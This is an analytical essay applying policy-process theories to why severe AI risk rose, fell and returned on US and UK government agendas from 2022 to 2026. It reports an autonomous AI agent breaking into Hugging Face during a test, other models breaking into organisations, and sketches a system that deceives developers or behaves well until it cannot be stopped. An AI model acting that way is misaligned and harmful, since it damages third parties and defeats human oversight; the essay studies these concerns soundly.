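# Why AI risk rose, fell and returned on government agendas: explanations from policy process theory

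## How issues reach government agendas, and the course of AI risk since 2022

Agenda setting is the process by which some problems get a government's attention while others, often just as serious, do not. Political scientists have studied it for more than half a century, in fields such as health, energy and crime. Severe AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass harm through loss of human control or through misuse, is a recent and unusual case. Few governments discussed it before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023 it rose quickly on the agendas of the United States and the United Kingdom. It became less prominent in 2024 and 2025, then returned in 2026 after security incidents involving the most capable models.

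Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, grew more capable throughout this period, even while government attention fell. According to an Associated Press report carried by the broadcaster WPXI in December 2026, people two years earlier knew AI mainly as a tool for looking things up and making images, whereas the newest models solve complex problems on their own and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. If governments attended to risks in proportion to their size, they should have been at least as concerned in 2025 as in 2023. Explaining why they were less concerned requires an account of how governments distribute their attention.

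### Why governments have agendas at all

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, observe that an almost unlimited number of problems could reach the top of the policy agenda, but very few do. They attribute this to bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that people make decisions without the time, information or knowledge to weigh every option. Policymakers therefore have to choose whom to trust and which signals to act on. More research reduces uncertainty, which is a lack of information, but it leaves ambiguity, which arises when people can interpret the same facts in several ways. They give the example of tobacco, which people have seen over five decades as a popular product that brings jobs and tax revenue, as a harmful substance that adults are free to use, and as part of a public health epidemic. Frontier AI models are also open to several interpretations.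 Testing whether a model can find security flaws in software doesn't settle whether a minister should think of it first as an export industry or as a hazard.

John Kingdon, whose *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) shaped much of the field, distinguished conditions from problems. People put up with a condition, but it becomes a problem when they come to believe that somebody should do something about it. According to the textbook chapter *Agenda-setting*, the European Union took up overweight as an issue in 2005, although the effects on health had been apparent long before. The EU could not act on the issue until then, because policymakers must pay attention to an issue before they can act on it.

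Attention to a problem does not always follow its severity. *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013) describes an example from American crime policy in the mid-1980s. Rising crime drew media and public attention, which led to more policymaking, which drew more attention. This cycle continued after the crime rate had stopped rising. There is no obvious reason why attention could not also fade while a problem is still growing.

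### The public, governmental and decision agendas

The public agenda is the set of issues that concern citizens and the news media. The governmental agenda is the set of problems that officials are paying serious attention to at a given time. This definition goes back to Kingdon, and the open textbook chapter *Agendas and Agenda Setting* repeats it. The decision agenda is the narrower set of problems on which officials are about to make a binding decision.

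An issue can stay on the public agenda for years without getting any further. In *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, a review for the Brookings Institution, Signé (2026) reports Schiff's finding that public attention on social media influenced the attention of Congress when people discussed the economics of AI, but not when they discussed its ethics. Wolfe and colleagues point out that what a government does also changes what the public wants from it, so public concern is partly a product of earlier policy.

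The step from the governmental to the decision agenda is harder, and the AI Kill Switch Act shows how an issue can stall there. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would have the Department of Homeland Security require the companies behind the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down. The department could also order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, and a company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

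Congress was paying attention to AI. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that by mid-September members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a legislature without consensus and a president opposed to regulation, and *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged the window for action before the November elections "essentially shut". In late November the Kill Switch Act was still in committee. Lieu wanted to pass it before the old Congress ended, and he had just won a place in his party's leadership, so it may still advance. Until a binding decision is near, though, the problem is only on the governmental agenda.

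The bill's text shows how loosely a proposal can fit a problem. It covers incidents outside structured testing, and systems that a company offers to others. But the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

Different institutions can also have different decision agendas at the same time. In the autumn of 2023, President Joe Biden issued a binding executive order that required developers to report powerful new models to the Commerce Department. The Senate spent those months on private briefings and "insight forums", and the leading bills, which the Washington Examiner's *Rise of the chatbot* (2023) lists, remained proposals. AI risk therefore reached the agenda in 2023 in a stronger sense at the White House than in Congress.

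### What governments have meant by AI risk

Officials who say they are worried about AI may have different risks in mind. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it. Human extinction is the extreme case. Senator Bernie Sanders was concerned about this risk when he proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence.

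Misuse is a separate worry, in which someone uses an AI system to cause harm and the system may work exactly as that person intends. The usual examples are cyberattacks on power or water systems and the engineering of pathogens. A government can take misuse seriously while regarding loss of control as science fiction, and it can assign misuse to its security services, which already deal with hostile people.

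Present social harms are the broadest category and include discrimination by automated decisions, job losses, the effects of chatbots on children and, lately, the electricity bills of people who live near data centres. Severe AI risk is a separate category that covers loss of control, and misuse that could cause mass harm.

Some cases do not fit neatly into one category. Faked videos of candidates, which Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer put at the top of his legislative list for 2024, involve deliberate misuse, but nobody expects them to cause mass casualties. The Hugging Face breach caused the kind of harm that security agencies associate with hackers, but the attacker was software that had gone beyond the limits of its test. Officials could classify the breach as a cybersecurity problem or as a loss of control, and the choice affects which remedies look sensible.

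Distinguishing these meanings matters because people often mistake a rise in talk about AI for a rise in concern about severe risk. The legislative framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026 called for protecting children, holding down electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and educating Americans in the use of AI. None of these goals concerns loss of control. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties spoke about jobs, utility bills and children's safety in the election campaign that followed.

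An NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres had weighed heavily with more than half of voters, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, took the election as an apparent mandate to address AI policy. The figure is hard to interpret because the poll paired the two subjects, and someone who votes against a local data centre may have no view about rogue systems. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought instead that AI had decided few votes outside certain local contests. Still, the public has some concern about severe risk, as the Associated Press report found overwhelming support for making human control of AI a government priority.

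### The course of events, 2022 to 2026

| Phase | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| | 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. |
| | 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction risk. |
| | 21 July 2023 | Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House. |
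| | 13 September 2023 | Schumer holds the first Senate insight forum on AI. |
| | 30 October 2023 | Biden signs his executive order on AI. |
| | 1–2 November 2023 | The United Kingdom hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. |
| Decline | 29 September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from frontier AI. |
| | 5 November 2024 | Donald Trump wins the US presidential election. |
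| | 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order. |
| | 10–11 February 2025 | France hosts the AI Action Summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. |
| | 14 February 2025 | The United Kingdom renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. |
| | 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers. |
| | 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws. |
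| Return | June 2026 | Trump orders work on a voluntary framework with frontier developers. |
| | 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses its agent's breach of Hugging Face. |
| | 23 July 2026 | Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act. |
| | 29 September 2026 | Trump and the heads of six technology companies sign a voluntary accord on AI safety. |
| | 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress, to take office in January 2027. |

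The decline occurred mainly in national governments. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, illustrates it with the change from a "Safety" summit in Britain to an "Action" summit in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance told the audience that he had not come to talk about AI safety. She mentions changes of government, more urgent business, and a stronger sense of international competition as possible causes. California's law of September 2025, however, came at a low point for the subject in Washington, and a count of federal activity alone would not include it.

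AI risk began returning to the government agenda before the breach of Hugging Face in July. *AI After The Midterms* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, lists the June order on a voluntary framework among the administration's policy instruments. Any explanation that attributes the return entirely to the breach has to account for that order.

It is unclear how far AI risk will return to the government's agenda. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. By 4 December, Congress had before it three proposals that would let the government block the release of dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called two of them the most comprehensive to date. None of the three had become law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can still veto them. National Law Review's *Blue Wave,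 New AI Rules?* predicts that both obstacles will outlast the change of majority.

### Four theories of attention and policy change

Four bodies of theory address different questions about this history. Research on focusing events concerns why a problem comes up at a particular moment. It attributes the timing to a sudden, rare event that causes or reveals harm, and that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. Thomas Birkland, whose work Signé summarises, found that such events are not enough to produce policy by themselves, and that much depends on whether organised groups are ready to use them. Kingdon's multiple streams framework addresses why attention so often ends without a policy. Kingdon held that a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political climate develop largely independently, and that major change needs all three during a short policy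 window. The theory of epistemic communities, which Peter Haas developed in the study of international policy, concerns whose account officials accept when a problem is too technical for them to judge. It emphasises networks of recognised experts who share values, causal beliefs, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's punctuated equilibrium theory addresses why the same institutions produce years of small adjustments and then an abrupt change. Baumgartner and Jones attribute this pattern to the prevailing image of an issue and the institutions that control it, and they expect large changes when a new image or new participants break that control.

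Most of the evidence on AI risk as an agenda item comes from the United States and the United Kingdom, but the theories have been applied more widely. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 substantial applications of multiple streams between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries, with 132 studies of the United States and 53 of the United Kingdom. Kingdon built the model on the American federal government, where a president can raise a problem and still fail to get a law. In Britain, one party can dominate Parliament and lawmaking. A prime minister with a secure majority who takes up AI risk faces far fewer obstacles to a binding decision, so an explanation of American inaction based on vetoes and the 60-vote rule cannot account for British inaction.

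## Measuring attention to AI risk

The history so far is a list of events: open letters, summits, orders and a veto. Events are easy to pick to suit a story, so it helps to check them against counts. Researchers have counted hearings, bills, speeches, news articles, social media posts and poll answers about AI. Most of the official counts rose or held steady in 2024 and 2025, when AI risk supposedly lost its place on government agendas. This doesn't rule out a decline, because the counts mostly measure something other than AI risk's place on those agendas.

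### What the official counts contain

Congress heard 18 witnesses at hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The 2023 and 2025 figures can fairly be compared because each year was the first of a new Congress. The number of witnesses fell by just over a fifth between those years, but in 2025 it was still more than five times as high as in 2022.

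Witness counts are a reasonable but imperfect proxy for committee time. A panel of eight counts four times as much as a panel of two, though each may take one morning. Private meetings add no witnesses to the count, so the 2023 figure probably excludes the Senate's insight forums. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37% in the one that began in 2025, while government's share fell from 35% to 10% and academia's from 26% to 15%.

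The other main series come from the same index, partly from the previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

| Indicator | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI bills introduced in Congress | 171 | 221 | – |
| Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings, 75 countries | 1,557 | 1,889 | – |
| AI laws enacted by US states | 49 | 131 | 150 |
| AI regulations issued by US federal agencies | 25 | 59 | 58 |

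The 2026 edition does not continue the first two series, so they stop just where the decline should be deepest.

Introducing a bill is a weak sign of commitment. A member of Congress can do it with little effort, to please a constituency or become associated with an issue, and Congress passed only four AI bills in 2024. The number of bills introduced is therefore a measure of the governmental agenda, while the number of laws passed comes closer to measuring the decision agenda.

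The broadest measure of attention in parliamentary debate is the number of mentions of AI, which rose by 21% in 2024. That year's total averages about 25 mentions per country, so a few parliaments that discuss AI often could shift it. The count also doesn't show what speakers were worried about, since a British MP's question about software for reading hospital scans adds as much to the total as one about loss of control.

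Most of these counts come from searching official databases for the phrase "artificial intelligence", so they include long spending bills with one paragraph on AI. They also include orders that remove regulation. Stanford HAI, for example, counts Trump's order replacing Biden's policy on AI safety as one of the federal regulations of 2025. The Executive Office of the President issued 28 of that year's 58 regulations, and several of them aimed to reduce regulation. The total stayed steady even though concern about risk fell.

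Changes in method can also change the counts. In the 2025 edition, Russia had passed 20 AI laws since 2016, the same number as Portugal and second only to the United States. The 2026 edition, which uses a different method, lists Russia among the countries that have passed very few or none.

### Volume, share and subject

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress holds 20 hearings on AI in one year and 100 in the next, and that somebody raises extinction at 5 of them in the first year and 10 in the second. The number of hearings that mention extinction has doubled, but their share of all AI hearings has fallen from 25% to 10%. An advocate who reports that attention has doubled and a critic who reports that other subjects have crowded extinction out would both be telling the truth.

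A third invented year could bring a decline in any of three ways:

| Invented case | AI hearings | Hearings that raise extinction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Year 2 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Year 3, with a fall in volume | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Year 3, with a fall in share | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Year 3, with a change of subject | 100 | 2 | 2% |

In a fall in volume, Congress loses interest in AI as a whole and discusses extinction less, along with every other AI topic. In a pure fall in share, Congress spends as much time on extinction as before but more on the rest of AI policy. In a change of subject, Congress holds hearings at the same rate, but members talk about other things instead of extinction.

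The real figures rule out a general loss of interest in AI in 2024 and 2025. Bills, mentions and state laws all rose in 2024, state laws rose again in 2025, and the number of federal regulations levelled off at more than twice its 2023 level. The number of witnesses at hearings was the only measure that fell.

The share of attention given to severe risk is harder to establish, because none of these series counts it separately. Stanford HAI sorts witnesses into twelve subject areas, none of which is extinction or loss of control. Between 2017 and 2025 it counted 113 witnesses under general AI governance and 74 under national security and defence. A witness who testified about rogue systems could be in either group.

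Indirect evidence suggests that attention shifted from severe risk to other AI issues. The 2024 and 2025 state laws described by Stanford HAI mostly deal with faked videos, discrimination in hiring and housing, mental health chatbots, and labels on AI-generated images. California's SB 53 is an exception. Trump's 2025 orders concerned data centres, exports, schools and the removal of state rules. Even in 2026, after severe risk had returned to the agenda, candidates for office mostly discussed other issues. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* cites a Washington Post analysis that found mentions of AI on campaign websites in at least 45 states. Data centres made up by far the largest share of the AI policies discussed.

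The decline of 2024 and 2025 therefore looks mainly like a change of subject, as national leaders moved from safety towards competition. If total attention holds steady, such a change reduces the share given to severe risk. Officials probably also discussed extinction less often in absolute terms, as the Paris summit and the repeal of Biden's order suggest. Counting mentions of AI can't confirm this, because it would require reading the transcripts and coding what each speaker feared.

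The return in 2026 is too recent for the annual series, and the partial figures are easy to misread. Bullis reported in September that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills. That is far fewer than the 221 of 2024, probably because a journalist counts bills about AI, while a keyword search also picks up bills that mention it in passing.

### Whether the public leads policymakers

A change in official attention could start with the public. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested this in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024). He collected about 4.9 million public messages on Twitter about AI from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 messages on AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles. Using text analysis, he identified three ways of presenting AI. The innovation frame emphasises growth and productivity, the competition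 frame the contest with China, and the ethics frame social and moral problems such as bias, transparency and safety.

Members of Congress used the ethics frame in 28% of their messages about AI. The public used it in 5% of theirs and used the innovation frame in 19%. The ethics frame appeared in 68% of the newspaper articles, but that figure is not comparable with the others because a long article can include the vocabulary of several frames.

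Schiff turned the counts into time series and looked for a lead and a lag. His methods were ARIMA models, which account for a series' own trend and momentum, and vector autoregression, which predicts each group's attention from the past attention of all the groups. In a simplified version that looks back one period, the equation for Congress is:

C(t) = a + b·C(t−1) + p·P(t−1) + m·M(t−1) + error

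C, P and M stand for the attention of Congress, the public and the media, and t is the period. The term with b captures Congress's tendency to keep discussing the same topics. If p is clearly above zero, public attention helps predict what Congress will discuss next, even after accounting for that tendency and for media attention. A matching equation with P on the left tests whether Congress leads the public.

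Public attention to AI predicted later attention in Congress, and Schiff found no other comparably strong relationship among the three groups. As Signé's review noted, the effect held for the economics of AI but not for its ethics. Schiff had thought the public might have a special influence on ethics, because ordinary people bear the consequences of faulty or unfair systems. The public's lead over Congress is notable because a study of 100 policy topics by Barberá and colleagues (2019), which Schiff cites, found that the general public does not lead the priorities of Congress.

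The timing alone does not show that the public influenced Congress. Both groups might be reacting to the same product launch, with Congress slower to post, and Schiff warns that his methods give only limited support for causal claims. People who write about AI on Twitter are also an unusual sample of the public, and the congressional sample is small, at 1,477 messages over three years, or fewer than ten a week.

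The larger difficulty for severe risk is the period the data cover, which ends three years before ChatGPT and includes only one presidency. The data also count safety as part of the ethics frame, and Schiff notes that a separate "AI safety" frame has since become more popular. His result gives some reason to doubt that public worry pushed Congress towards the risks of AI, but it can't be applied to 2023 without new data.

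### Whether expert warnings raised public interest

The warnings of 2023 were meant for a wide audience, and the press covered them heavily. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found "little strong evidence" that the warnings had increased public interest in AI regulation. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

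In polls, by contrast, around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, and that figure held roughly steady. But many people will agree that an issue is worrying without ranking it among their main concerns. When Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

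Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They suggest that this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is a counterexample because it moved public opinion on a threat just as deadly. They attribute the difference to many viewers' memories of the bombed cities of the Second World War, since nobody has comparable memories of a rogue AI.

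This evidence has limits. The authors work for campaigning and advocacy organisations, and their paper argues for a campaign about everyday harms. They do accept that AI could cause extinction, so they had no motive to belittle that warning. Search volume is an imperfect measure of public demand, since people can support a law without looking it up. Tools that report search volume also usually scale it to a peak, so a subject can appear near zero simply because a more popular one is on the same chart.

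Even with those reservations, the findings make it hard to explain the official record by public opinion. Governments took up severe AI risk in 2023 without a visible surge in public demand, and they moved away from it while public concern about loss of control held steady. The experts who signed the warnings may have reached officials directly. Trippenbach and colleagues observe that when the public gives an issue low priority, elites and institutions largely determine the outcome.

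### What the 2026 exit polls measured

In November 2026, American voters gave pollsters seemingly contradictory answers about AI. The NBC exit poll and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) both reported that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. A week after the vote, Brent Buchanan, the founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, described a post-election poll in which AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

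Both results can be right. Voters who are asked whether something was a factor can say yes to any number of things, and most do. In the same exit polls, CBS News (2026) found that roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living, so "over half" is a middling result. When voters had to choose the single most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Cygnal appears to have asked this kind of question, on which an issue that every voter ranks fourth would score zero.

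Voters can give AI a low score on such a question and still care about it. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Voters also acted on their views where they could vote on the issue. Mills reports that the side opposing data centre development won 40 of 41 local contests.

None of these numbers measures concern about severe risk. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, in which 65% opposed having data centres in their community. When people were asked to explain why in their own words, 28% of answers mentioned environmental damage, 15% quality of life and 10% utility costs, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. One respondent in this last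 group wanted the technology proven safe before large-scale deployment, which comes close to a worry about severe risk. The other answers quoted are about water, noise and bills.

Neither the exit polls nor Cygnal's poll can show whether attention rose or fell, because that requires the same question at two dates.

### The issue-attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay prompted by American concern about pollution, the economist Anthony Downs proposed a general pattern for how public interest in an issue rises and falls. He called it the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

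| Stage | What Downs described | The record on severe AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-problem | A bad condition exists and alarms some experts, but the public has not noticed. | Before November 2022 some researchers were warning of it and few governments discussed it. |
| Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm | Dramatic events alarm the public, and people believe that society can solve the problem quickly. | In 2023 leaders held a summit, made commitments and founded safety institutes. Evidence of public alarm is thin. |
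| Realising the cost of progress | People learn that a solution needs money and sacrifice, and that some groups benefit from the problem. | In 2024 critics of SB 1047 argued that it would stifle AI development, and the governor vetoed it. |
| Gradual decline of intense interest | People become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue takes over. | In 2025 national governments turned to growth and competition. Public concern held steady. |
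| Post-problem | The issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals, while the institutions created earlier survive. | Britain kept its institute under a new name, and California passed SB 53. |

The third stage of Downs's cycle fits well, because he thought many problems persist when they come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and a profitable AI industry is such an arrangement. The fifth stage fits too. Downs expected a problem that had been through the cycle to get more attention on average than one the public had never discovered, and Congress still heard 102 witnesses on AI in 2025, though not all of them spoke about risk.

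Downs's second and fourth stages fit AI risk only if "the public" means officials and the press. Downs described a mass audience that becomes excited and then bored. Here, governments became excited and then turned to other things, while the public remained fairly concerned and fairly inattentive throughout. Downs also observed that problems are often worse before they are discovered than after, whereas frontier AI became more capable every year.

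Downs's theory ends with attention declining, but it also allows for a return like the one in 2026. He added that a problem that had once gained national prominence could sporadically recapture public interest, and that parts of it could attach themselves to whatever problem had since become central. Both happened in 2026. Attention to severe risk returned after the Hugging Face breach, and some of the distrust of AI went into local fights over data centres.

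That agreement is weak support for the theory, because a model that predicts a decline and also allows for a revival rules out very little. The model also doesn't explain why the revival came in 2026 rather than 2025. In Downs's account, boredom drives the cycle, and people can get bored whether or not the problem is getting worse. If attention returned because AI systems had begun to do what people feared in 2023, officials were responding to a change in the condition itself, and the cycle explains little of the revival.

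The duration of the revival would be a better test. Downs expected revivals to be occasional, and by December 2026 this one had lasted about six months. If Congress is still holding hearings on loss of control in 2028, without a new incident to prompt them, AI risk will no longer be following his cycle.

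## Focusing events from ChatGPT to the incidents of 2026

A focusing event could explain the timing, which Downs's cycle does not explain. Three plausible candidates for AI are OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, Anthropic's announcement of its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

### Birkland's five conditions

According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's own experience. With a definition that broad, a historian could find a focusing event behind almost any law. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), a book on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, narrowed the term to events that meet five conditions.

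A focusing event must be sudden, so that officials and interest groups have little time to prepare. An earthquake qualifies, and so does even a hurricane, which gives a few days' notice. The event must be relatively rare, since people get used to frequent events. It must do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm in future, so a near miss can count. The actual or possible harm must fall on a definable place or community of interest, such as a stretch of coast or the users of one technology. Policymakers and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time, which leaves officials little chance to agree on an account of it in private.

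Birkland calls an event that meets these conditions a *potential* focusing event. Observers can check the conditions within days, but they have to wait to learn how much attention the event will attract.

DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, tested the COVID-19 pandemic against the definition and found that it fit poorly. Pandemics are rare and this one did enormous harm, but it took weeks to reach the United States, it affected the whole world, and American health officials knew about the virus before most of the public did. It still dominated the agenda. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of new diseases in the Congressional Record over 103 quarters from 1995, and estimated that COVID-19 had more than twice the effect of avian influenza, the next strongest. Congress passed eleven laws in response between March and August 2020. An event can therefore fit Birkland's conditions poorly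 and still affect attention.

### How an event turns into pressure

Alarm fades quickly, and in Birkland's account it affects policy mainly through organised groups. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated their field, and that groups often tried afterwards either to expand the issue, by involving people who had previously ignored it, or to contain it. A group that wants change presents the event as proof that existing policy failed, then proposes a policy that it says would have prevented the event.

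*Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019), a conference paper, describes both strategies after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Environmental groups testified to Congress more often than before and named particular spills, while oil companies testified less often and spoke about oil spills in general. The outcome favored the environmental groups, as the spill ended a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

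Supporters of change have to act before public alarm fades, while opponents gain from delay because people eventually start to think about what a remedy would cost.

DeLeo and colleagues note that the people responsible for a problem can escape blame if they persuade others that nobody could have foreseen the event. A company whose software has caused damage therefore has a reason to call it a surprise, while its critics have a reason to blame the company's decisions.

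### Indicators, creeping crises and warning shots

An indicator is a measure of a problem that officials can follow over time, such as the crime rate or the number of influenza cases. For AI, it might be the number of security flaws that a model can find in a standard set of programs. Indicators can show that a problem is getting worse, but they seldom give a minister a reason to act immediately. Kingdon thought indicators often needed a push from an event.

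DeLeo and colleagues argue that indicators and events differ in degree, since an indicator that rises fast enough can shock people as a disaster does. They classify crises by how fast the evidence accumulates and how long the effects last. The SARS outbreak of 2003 was fast and short, avian influenza was slow and long, and COVID-19 was fast and long. Crisis researchers often call a crisis that arrives and ends quickly "fast-burning". A "creeping" crisis builds over months or years, and small incidents attract attention and then lose it.

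The growth in AI capabilities from 2023 to 2025 resembles a creeping crisis. The pace changed in 2026, with the Mythos announcement in April, the Hugging Face breach in July, and Anthropic's disclosure nine days later that its own models had broken into three organisations. This sequence resembles COVID-19 more than an earthquake. If the comparison holds, governments should have several opportunities to act. They may use them to manage the latest emergency, as Congress did in 2020, when it funded relief and testing but did little to prevent another pandemic.

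Writers on AI safety use the term "warning shot" for an incident that does limited damage but shows that something much worse could happen. Many focusing events are not warning shots. A hurricane, for example, can focus attention on building codes without being an early sign of some greater danger. A warning shot can also fail to become a focusing event, for instance if a model deceives its developers in a laboratory test and only specialists read the results. More importantly, people who speak of warning shots often assume that the audience will draw the right lesson, while Birkland's definition of a focusing event does not include that assumption.

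People who expect warning shots reason that weaker AI systems will fail before stronger ones and do less damage. Sceptics reply that a system capable of planning might behave well until it could no longer be stopped, so its first unmistakable failure would come too late to serve as a warning. They add that developers can explain away any lesser incident as a bug and fix only that bug. The Hugging Face breach counts against the sceptics' first argument, at least for current models, because an AI agent did visible but limited damage and people contained it. The breach does not settle whether developers will dismiss such incidents as isolated bugs.

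### Three events compared

| Condition | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Mythos, April 2026 | Hugging Face breach, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes, in how fast people took it up | For the public, but officials had some notice | Yes |
| Relatively rare | Partly, since OpenAI had released popular tools before | Yes, since companies seldom withhold a model as too dangerous | Yes, though Anthropic soon disclosed similar cases |
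| Harmful, or revealing greater harm | Little visible harm, and no agreement on what it revealed | No reported harm, but a specific possible one | Limited harm, and a possible greater one |
| Concentrated on a place or community | No | Yes, on banks and makers of widely used software | Yes, on one company and the developers who use it |
| Public and officials learn together | Yes | No | Largely |

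#### The release of ChatGPT

*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public debate about ChatGPT, calls the chatbot's launch both a focusing event and a media event, Daniel Dayan and Elihu Katz's term for a staged occasion designed to attract and coordinate public attention. The two labels conflict under Birkland's definition, which limits focusing events to those that the main participants cannot plan to their own advantage. The staging is easy to exaggerate, since OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, but the company did choose what to release and when.

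The harm condition is a bigger obstacle. Most people first met ChatGPT as something useful or amusing. Observers could see it as a threat to jobs, a way to cheat at school, or an early step towards systems that nobody controls, and nothing about the launch favoured one interpretation over another.

The official response was slow. In January 2023 Ted Lieu, who would later introduce the AI Kill Switch Act, put forward a House resolution, written by ChatGPT, that urged Congress to examine AI. The White House called in the heads of leading AI companies in May, five months after ChatGPT's release. By then officials were also responding to the open letter of March, and the statement on extinction risk followed within weeks. After the Exxon Valdez spill, by contrast, people could see that oil had reached the shore without experts alerting them.

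*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) suggests that politicians did not lead the debate in Sweden either. It examines opinion articles on AI published in leading Swedish newspapers since the early 2010s, and its preliminary finding is that academics steered the discussion while politicians were relatively quiet. The difference is probably smaller outside opinion pages, since professors often write for them and ministers have other ways to make their views known.

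ChatGPT fits Kingdon's idea of a symbol better than Birkland's idea of a focusing event. Kingdon's example was the CAT scanner, which came to represent rising medical costs to people who already sensed them. ChatGPT similarly gave officials a concrete example of AI progress, but other people had to tell them why it might be dangerous.

#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos in the second week of April 2026 and limited access to about 40 technology companies, according to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model* (2026). The company said it did this because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. The model had hurt nobody, and the warning, which was also good publicity, came from Anthropic itself. The general trend had some independent support. In *AI risks are here*, Bracy (2026) quotes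 Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute, who said that attacks with new models sometimes needed very little human input. He added that the institute's simulated targets may lack some of the defences of real ones.

Officials responded quickly. On 7 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about Anthropic's Mythos model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s AI model scare sparks urgent US warning to bank CEOs*. They could act quickly partly because Anthropic had discussed the model with American officials before the release. Officials therefore knew before the public did, as they had with COVID-19, so the case does not meet Birkland's condition that both learn of an event at the same time. This early notice seems to have helped put the issue on the agenda. Birkland's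 condition makes sense for disasters that officials might want to play down, but it may matter less when a company brings them the bad news.

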